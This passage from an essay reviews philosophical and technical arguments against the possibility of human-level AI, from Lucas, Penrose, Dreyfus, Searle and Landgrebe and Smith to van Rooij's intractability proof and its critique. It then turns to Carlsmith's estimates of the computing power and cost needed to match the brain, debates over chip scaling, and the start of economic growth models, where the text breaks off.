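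Penrose anticipated this reply. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), his broad argument assumes that the procedures mathematicians use should all be knowable, and he offered further arguments against the view that they unwittingly follow an unfathomable algorithm. The assumption is hard to defend, because people recognise faces without knowing how, and they may check proofs in a similar way. Engineers can already run large neural networks whose workings they cannot fully understand.

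A simpler answer is that mathematicians make mistakes. Turing, who died in 1954, gave this answer years before Lucas published. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes him as observing that the argument depends on the machine never making errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". A machine that sometimes contradicts itself and then corrects the mistake is not a consistent formal system, so Gödel's theorem does not limit it in the way Lucas needs. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) rebuilds the argument with Turing machines in place of Gödel's theorem, but it also depends on the absence of error. It concludes that at least one human being cannot be both Turing computable and, in a specific sense, sound. One can accept this conclusion and infer that people are unsound rather than non-computable.

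Recent work in logic has not repaired Lucas's argument. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to those models combined with a program that verifies their output. The same limit applies, according to the paper, to human mathematical reasoning if it is modelled as a finite formal system. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an AI system that is both accurate and trusted to be accurate must fail at some tasks that a person can easily and provably solve. The result resembles Lucas's conclusion, but the person's advantage depends on trusting the system's accuracy, much as Lucas's depended on knowing that F is consistent. The paper expressly does not aim to separate all AI from human reasoning.

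*Provability of Consistency* (2026) makes a different objection to Lucas and Penrose. It accepts that a formal system cannot prove Gödel's consistency sentence, but argues that this sentence demands more than consistency itself does. It argues that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can verify its own consistency in a sense that the paper traces to the mathematician David Hilbert. If so, machines lack the limitation that Lucas thought he had found. Logicians may disagree about which sentence best captures consistency, but the earlier replies do not depend on the answer.

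If the argument were sound, it would show that no digital computer can match a human mathematician, but it would not rule out other kinds of machine. Lucas concluded that no machine can, but only because he thought a machine must, by its nature, embody a formal system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, places the argument among those that concern input and output, because it implies that people can arrive at truths that no program could derive. Penrose thinks that the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build artificial systems that use the same processes.

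Even for digital computers, the consequences of Penrose's argument for transformative AI would be uncertain. A chemist never needs to establish the Gödel sentence of her own mind. The argument would count against the possibility of machine scientists only if people also used the non-computable ability that Penrose inferred from this odd case in ordinary research.

### Bodies, and systems that mathematics cannot model

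Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that skilled people mostly do not follow rules. He thought an experienced driver relies on bodily skill built up in many similar situations, which no list of instructions captures. His main target was the AI of his time, which represented knowledge as symbols and manipulated them by explicit rules.

As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as networks of simple connected units do. Today's leading AI systems are networks of roughly that kind, so his argument, if sound, counted against the methods of 1972. His point about bodies is still relevant, but it is compatible with premise 1, which includes the body and surroundings. If thinking depends on having a body, engineers can build a robot body or simulate one, at extra cost.

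In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) make the much stronger claim that AGI is "for mathematical reasons impossible". They are materialists, so they accept premise 1. They reject premise 2 because they think nobody can obtain the necessary mathematical model. Computers run algorithms, algorithms implement models, and in their view mathematics can model a complex system only partially and for limited purposes. They call a system complex if its elements depend on one another and on context, it evolves, it never settles into equilibrium, and the set of states it can occupy changes. Their main example is the human organism in its environment.

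Landgrebe and Smith's case centres on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one instance of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over many gamblers is a very poor guide to any one gambler's future. Each gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who starts with $100 and has one win and one loss ends up with $90, a loss of about 5% a round, and over a long run almost every gambler loses nearly everything.

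They think that human behaviour and the world people act in are also non-ergodic, and far less regular than this gamble. A machine-learning system adjusts itself to make few errors on past data, which guarantees good performance later only if the later cases come from the same statistical distribution. They argue that no training set can be an adequate sample of what human intelligence has to deal with, because in a non-ergodic world the later cases won't come from that distribution.

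A machine that learns from a limited past has no guarantee of success in a future that differs from it, but that doesn't make general intelligence impossible. People are in the same position, and though they often fail, they manage well enough to count as intelligent.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, criticised this demand for precision in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He notes that their book requires an emulation good enough to predict human behaviour, for which "inexact predictions are insufficient", and asks why a machine should have to meet a standard that humans don't. Human drivers are not mathematically guaranteed to be safe, and a self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents would be an improvement even if it sometimes crashed. He argues that human intelligence covers a range and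 that an AGI only has to fall within it.

Predicting a mind's behavior may be the wrong test of whether a machine can do what the mind does. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), an earlier reply to a critic, compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. But a forecast has to match the actual weather, while a machine scientist doesn't have to match what any particular scientist would have said next. Similarly, a factory can make a die as fair as an existing one even though nobody can predict how either will land.

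In their 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could specify the quantum state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain, along with its constantly changing surroundings. They do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, which narrows the dispute. Their objection would be decisive if an emulation had to start from individual particles. Whether it must is an empirical question, and most proposals start from cells and their connections. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a living scientist's brain also follows a single trajectory, and an exact simulation of her could do her job.

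Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against one argument for AI. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, and enthusiasts sometimes infer that a large enough network could be a mind. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training on finite data will find them. The theorem also assumes a fixed function on a fixed domain, and they think intelligent behaviour is not such a function. The theorem is therefore weak support for the capability claim, but the argument from the brain does not use it.

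Their argument, if sound, would show only that no present method will succeed, which is less than the title of their book suggests. Rapaport points out that they wrote that complex systems fail to meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves room for unknown types. He adds that a complex-systems textbook they cite describes such systems as algorithmic. Smith himself said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. Such a revolution may be unlikely, but no law rules it out.

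Landgrebe and Smith think that recent AI's test scores prove little. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. When a harder test built partly from private code first appeared, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test's greater difficulty explains some of the gap.

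Leaked answers make scores too high, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Leaked answers also cannot explain the AI proofs of previously unproved theorems. Showing that a test is unreliable removes evidence that machines have a capability, but it is not evidence that they could never have it. In a footnote, Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

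### Performance without understanding

John Searle's objection differs in granting that a machine could give the right answers. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. He receives questions written in Chinese and looks up which symbols to copy out in reply. Chinese readers outside find his answers sensible, but he understands none of the exchange. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the output. The philosopher Ned Block similarly argued that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent.

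Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Chalmers defends the related view that a system that duplicated a person's internal computational structure as well as their outputs would also duplicate the important internal aspects of mentality. The debate is unresolved, but the capability claim doesn't depend on it, because the room's answers are by stipulation as good as a Chinese speaker's. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He writes that systems with superintelligent outputs "will have a transformative impact on the rest of the world", whether or not they are truly conscious.

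If Searle is right, no digital computer understands anything just by running a program. But his thought experiment gives no reason to think that a lack of understanding would limit the work a computer could do or eventually make its answers worse.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most technical recent argument that engineers will fail, even though they accept all three premises. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, and hence that some algorithm behaves as people do, but deny that anyone could find such an algorithm by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

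They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that gives a human-like response to a situation slightly more often than chance would. In symbols, her program A succeeds if

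Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in at most n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some power of n. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a program that was right 51% of the time could pass. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

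Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with n that it soon becomes astronomical. They show that an efficient solution would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, one receives samples that pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, and no known shortcut avoids searching through them in every case.

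The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
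5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so M cannot exist.

Like most results of this type, it relies on the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution. Nobody has proved this, but almost all computer scientists believe it, and few critics would challenge the result on that point.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies the weakness in how the argument uses D in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that D is at first the distribution of human behaviour, and M only has to learn from that. In step 2, however, M receives samples from an arbitrary distribution, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on those samples, in which case there is no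 contradiction.

To expose the error, he replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can efficiently learn to classify those images, although machines learned to do this years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

One could repair the logic by defining AI-by-Learning as learning from *any* distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. The theorem would then be true, but it would show only that no efficient method can learn every function that an efficient program can compute, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. It would not show that human behaviour is hard to learn. As Guerzhoy explains, a class of logic puzzles can be intractable even though many puzzles in it are easy because of their special structure.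 Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to have the regularities of natural images.

This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a minimum difficulty for the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the engineer fails with perfect data and a very low standard for success, real engineers with messy data must fail too. Those idealisations make her task easier, but requiring her method to cope with arbitrary distributions makes it harder, and nobody has shown that her task is easier overall than the real one.

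A better proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. Guerzhoy considers whether part of human behaviour might be unlearnable because people can carry out scrambling procedures, such as those used in cryptography, that cannot be reversed from their outputs. But people generally do this with pen and paper, and a machine that also saw the intermediate steps might learn the procedure. Learning would probably be easy if its training data included code for the procedure.

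Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems support their argument. They call these systems decoys, and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests often do reveal inhuman mistakes. But they also say that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's very low standard, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. The theorem describes only how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so it yields no prediction about any particular system at a fixed level of complexity.

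If the proof were sound, the right program would still exist, but no present or future method of learning from samples of behaviour would reliably find it in a reasonable time. The proof would not cover whole brain emulation, because scanning a brain and copying its structure would use information beyond samples of behaviour.

It also concerns likeness to humans, which Karnofsky left out of his definition of transformative AI. A program that discovered cheap, clean energy by methods no physicist would think of might fail Dr. Ingenia's test completely. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour efficiently, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

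## How much computing power would it take to match the brain?

The claim that machines could do intellectual work for about the price of human labour is hard to test directly, because nobody can price a machine that hasn't been designed. But the brain already does this work, so one can estimate how much computation would reproduce what it does, and then look up what that much computation costs.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith made such an estimate for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing speed in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides a pair of numbers. He assumed the capability claim and looked for a speed sufficient for any cognitive task a brain can do. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It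 Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), summarises the four methods he used.

A computing speed that is enough to match the brain's abilities may be far more than the minimum needed. The brain is just one design, which evolution had to fit into a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a better design might need less computation.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that branches to other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another cell, it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. What happens inside a cell affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave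 out most of the chemistry.

The calculation for synapses has two steps:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Some earlier estimates assumed 100 spikes a second. The main reason for choosing a much lower rate is that spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second. At 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13, more than the whole body does. Recordings may have shown higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise tenfold.

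One operation per spike is enough if a spike adds a fixed amount, the weight of the synapse, to the receiving cell's voltage. But real synapses transmit unreliably, and the effect of a spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for that rise and fall, so allowing 100 per spike leaves 60 for whatever else the simple model omits.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not a spike has arrived. The amount of computation this takes depends heavily on the model.

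| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 per millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network that imitates a detailed simulation of a neuron | about 2 × 10⁷ per millisecond | about 2 × 10²¹ |

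Carlsmith thought matching the brain would not require a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron. He expected the computing power needed for learning to fall within the same range, though he was quite uncertain. He also thought the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread widely between cells, would add little, because most are slower or less precise than spikes.

A more detailed simulation of the brain could need far more computing power. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model of whole populations of neurons would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10⁴³. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which details affect how well the brain performs, and neuroscientists don't agree on that.

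### How complex is one neuron?

The model in the table that needs the most computing power comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues. Their work was unpublished when Carlsmith wrote and appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels in each layer. Most of the difficulty came from a type of receptor called NMDA. Once they removed its currents from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

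If every neuron did that much useful computing, the cost claim would be in serious doubt. But the seven-layer network is an upper limit, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller one would probably be enough. The seven-layer network also ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated, so much of the biological detail can evidently be summarised. It had to predict voltages and spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than thinking needs. Carlsmith adds that a system may take a lot of computing to simulate without being able to do that much computing itself, as with a hurricane forecast on a supercomputer.

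Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test: teaching a living neuron to classify handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than the simple models allow.

The shape of a neuron gives some reason to expect that fewer operations are needed. Inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites, and each branch may transform the sum of its inputs before passing the result on. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding each one takes 1 operation and each transformation takes 10. The total is 1,010 operations with no separate branches and 1,120, or 11% more, with ten branches of 100 inputs each. Because the branches form a tree, they cannot outnumber the inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

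This comparison may understate how much computing power dendrites add, because it assumes that both models process every input at every moment, while the synapse budget includes only the spikes that arrive. If a simulation had to recompute every branch each millisecond, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could raise that budget by a similar factor. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about the computing power needed to model when neurons fire.

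### Scaling up from parts of the brain

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

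Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ operations per image, and people can recognise roughly ten images a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he multiplied this by 100 to allow for fully human accuracy, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s. He then assumed that this kind of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and his other assumptions gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He described these inputs as "very made-up", and the result is best taken as a weak check that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

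The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated that spikes cross between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ connections in the brain each second. It also found that eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they could cross per second in a standard test. If brains have the same ratio, they perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to assume that they do, and Carlsmith did not vet the figures.

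### The limit set by heat

A physical law might cap the answer without any knowledge of how neurons work. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase no more than

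20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, and about 10²¹ if each erased eight. With multiplier circuits like today's, which erase many more bits per operation, it could perform about 10¹⁹.

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase with the energy it uses, not how much it can compute. In theory, a machine can carry out a calculation of any complexity while erasing very few bits. If the brain worked that way, we could infer little from its heat about how much computing it does. To get an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain, one also has to argue that the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to replace it.

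Several, though not all, of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith were confident that the brain's limit of 7 × 10²¹ is far above the FLOP/s needed to match it, and measurements of real cells support their view. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If that is typical of the brain, its 20 watts are enough to process only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second. It would be surprising if a brain that processed so few bits did the work of 10²¹ FLOP/s, although bits and FLOP are not equivalent.

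### What would it cost?

Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He stressed that experts have reached no consensus and that the right software may be very hard to create. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the entire range of mechanistic estimates, but nobody knew how to make it do a scientist's job.

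In 2020 an AI chip that cost $10,000 reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reaches about 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and the later B200 reaches about twice that. The H100 draws some 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, but at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity costs only 7 cents an hour. The main expense is the chip itself, which cloud companies have typically rented out for $2 to $4 an hour.

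Real programs use only part of a chip's maximum speed. *Research POV* (2025), by Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI, reports that training runs often use about 20% of it and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. The table uses a price of $3 an hour per H100.

| FLOP/s needed | Chips at full speed | Cost per hour at full speed | Cost per hour at 10% of full speed |
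|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $3 | $30 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $300 | $3,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | $3 million | $30 million |

Carlsmith's best guess makes the cost claim roughly true at recent prices, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard of $25 an hour. The cost is well below $25 if programmers can use the whole chip and slightly above it if they can't. At the top of the mechanistic range, prices would have to fall at least twelvefold to meet the standard. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a machine worker would be far too expensive to be economic, though a government might still pay for a few hours of one that could design a fusion reactor.

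The largest AI clusters now contain 100,000 or more of the latest chips. At the B200's speed, 100,000 chips provide 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. On paper, that is enough to match 200,000 brains if each takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 2,000 if each takes 10¹⁷, but only a fifth of one brain if it takes 10²¹.

### Memory and the movement of data

All these figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, but neither is guaranteed. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

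At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses fill 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses would take 1,250 chips, even though a single chip might be fast enough to do the arithmetic. Storing 10¹⁵ synapses would take 12,500 chips.

Many copies of a model can share one set of stored weights. The 1,250 chips would be fast enough to run about 1,250 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or about one chip per copy. A customer who wanted only one copy would still have to pay for nearly all the chips. If each copy learned from its own experience, as people do, the copies' weights would soon differ, and each copy would need nearly that many chips to itself. The number of chips could be lower if an AI needed far fewer stored numbers than the brain has synapses, which is possible.

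Moving data takes energy as well as time. Fetching data from memory outside the chip takes roughly 1,200 to 2,400 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication, according to figures the computer scientist John Hennessy gives in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*. AI chips cope by using each number many times once they have fetched it. The brain mostly avoids the problem, since a synapse both stores its weight and applies it.

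### Training costs more than running

Creating the software also takes computing power. In machine learning, this means training the program by running it on a huge number of examples. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A company could therefore own enough hardware to run a human-level AI but not enough to create one.

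If machines learned as efficiently as people, training them would take little computation. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has performed about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. A cluster of 100,000 B200s running at 20% of full speed would perform that many in about seven hours. But present methods need far more practice than people do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself to master Go, and a person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many.

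A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so thirty years of experience does not account for all the computation needed to produce an adult mind. Some forecasters therefore use the total computation performed by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries as a rough upper limit on what training would require. As a last resort, engineers could repeat the evolutionary search that produced human intelligence. Cotra put the total at around 10⁴¹ operations. At 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, that would take more than a thousand times the present age of the universe.

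Even 10⁴¹ is not a strict upper limit. If intelligence evolved on Earth only by extraordinary luck, as Shulman and Bostrom warned it might have, most repetitions of the search would fail. The total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived. But engineers can search with foresight, so they may need far less. The range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ is so wide that it is little help in predicting how much computation training will take.

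Spending on training has risen quickly. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI* estimates that training cost $20,000 to $100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $2 million to $10 million for GPT-3 in 2020, and at least $100 million for the largest models of 2023. But a developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies. If training cost $1 billion and a million copies each worked 2,000 hours, training would add 50 cents to the cost of each hour of work. High training costs may therefore delay the first transformative AI by decades without making its labour expensive.

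### Mapping and emulating real brains

Copying a brain would be another way to get the software. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed progress in recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect and simulating the result. They reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, which is a harder standard to meet than doing the same work as a brain.

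Mapping the connections between neurons has advanced furthest. A complete map of the connections in a nervous system is called a connectome. The first was published in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons, and researchers have since completed several for adult fruit flies. They have also imaged the whole brains of zebrafish larvae and traced the cells by computer, and people are now correcting the errors. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

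Recording neural activity is further behind. No method has captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. A connectome does not show how strongly or how quickly each cell responds, so modellers often have to guess. For example, by 2020, 34 years after the worm's connectome appeared, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that reproduce some of its specific behaviours.

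Raw computing speed has not been the main obstacle to simulating brains. One modern chip can simulate an insect's whole nervous system, and large clusters have run heavily simplified simulations at close to the scale of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing does, and that a shortage of data limits them most.

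Slow progress in emulation is therefore weak evidence that matching the brain takes more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But it also means nobody has checked the estimate against a working copy of even a small brain. An accurate emulation of a fly would let researchers remove one biological detail after another and see which ones the fly's behaviour depends on. Until then, researchers must rely on indirect arguments to choose between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP/s.

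### Could chips stop improving too soon?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making large AI models run on cheap hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that physical limits rule out AGI. He says smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less to shorten the distance data must travel, so memory now fills most of a chip. He thinks the performance of AI chips per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as cutting the precision of arithmetic from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4.

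He combines this with a general rule that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For years, better chips supplied that growth at little extra cost. He argues that without them, developers must pay the exponential cost themselves, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" before further growth becomes physically infeasible.

Prices partly support his view. The H100 is about ten times as fast as the $10,000 chip of 2020, but if it costs about $30,000, it is also three times as expensive, so a dollar buys roughly three times as much 16-bit computing.

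Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within a week. According to Together AI's summary, he argued that developers waste most of the speed their chips already have, and that the models of 2025 had trained on older hardware, so they didn't yet show the effect of the newest clusters. Fu and Dettmers repeated the disagreement on a podcast in January 2026 (The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*). Fu's first point offers only a limited gain, because going from 20% of a chip's speed to 100% is a fivefold improvement that can happen only once, much like the gains on Dettmers's list. His second point has held up better so far, since AI systems kept improving quickly through 2026.

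Existing chips already reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which matters more to the question of possibility. If that is enough to match a brain, the cost claim is roughly true even if chips never improve again, and only the software remains to be found. A permanent halt in chip progress would be decisive only if matching the brain required much more computing power. Dettmers may well think it does, since in 2015 he estimated the brain's speed at about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

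The limits he describes are also not laws of nature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, some ten million times Landauer's minimum for erasing 16 bits. Engineers may never close much of that gap with silicon chips that keep memory and processing apart, but the brain shows that other arrangements of matter can do better. A commenter on an earlier forum post, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, observed that a human mind develops on about 3 megawatt-hours of energy. That much electricity costs a few hundred dollars at ordinary prices, although the figure leaves out the energy used in evolving the brain's design.

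Dettmers's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He argues that robots will have a limited impact because data about the physical world are too expensive to collect. Karnofsky's science criterion doesn't require a machine that can fold laundry, although someone or something would still have to carry out the experiments. Dettmers accepts that machines can do much of people's desk work. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that people who don't use them will be left behind.

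## Would such machines transform the economy and society?

The impact claim is that machines able to do people's work for less than people charge would substantially change the world, because nothing else would hold the economy back enough to prevent it. Economists have examined this claim mainly with mathematical models of growth, and many of these models produce explosive growth once machines can replace people throughout the economy. Economists disagree much more about whether machines would replace people everywhere, and how fast.

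### A workforce that investment can build

An economy produces things with capital (buildings, equipment and software) and labour. Trammell and Korinek, in their review of the main growth models, note that the two are currently complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. A bakery that buys a second oven but hires no second baker gets little extra bread. In a standard textbook formula in which capital earns a third of all income, doubling the capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26%. The next doubling takes twice as much new capital and again adds 26%. Because of these diminishing returns, saving alone cannot sustain growth. Rich countries have kept growing by raising output per worker by about 2% a year.

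Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do.

1. A firm that wants more workers can build or buy them, so the workforce becomes a kind of capital.
2. Doubling the capital now doubles the workers as well as their tools, so output also doubles. Diminishing returns disappear, or weaken if the machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people.
3. The economy invests part of the extra output in more machines, which produce still more output.

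Once machines do most of the work, output grows at about the same rate as capital:

growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

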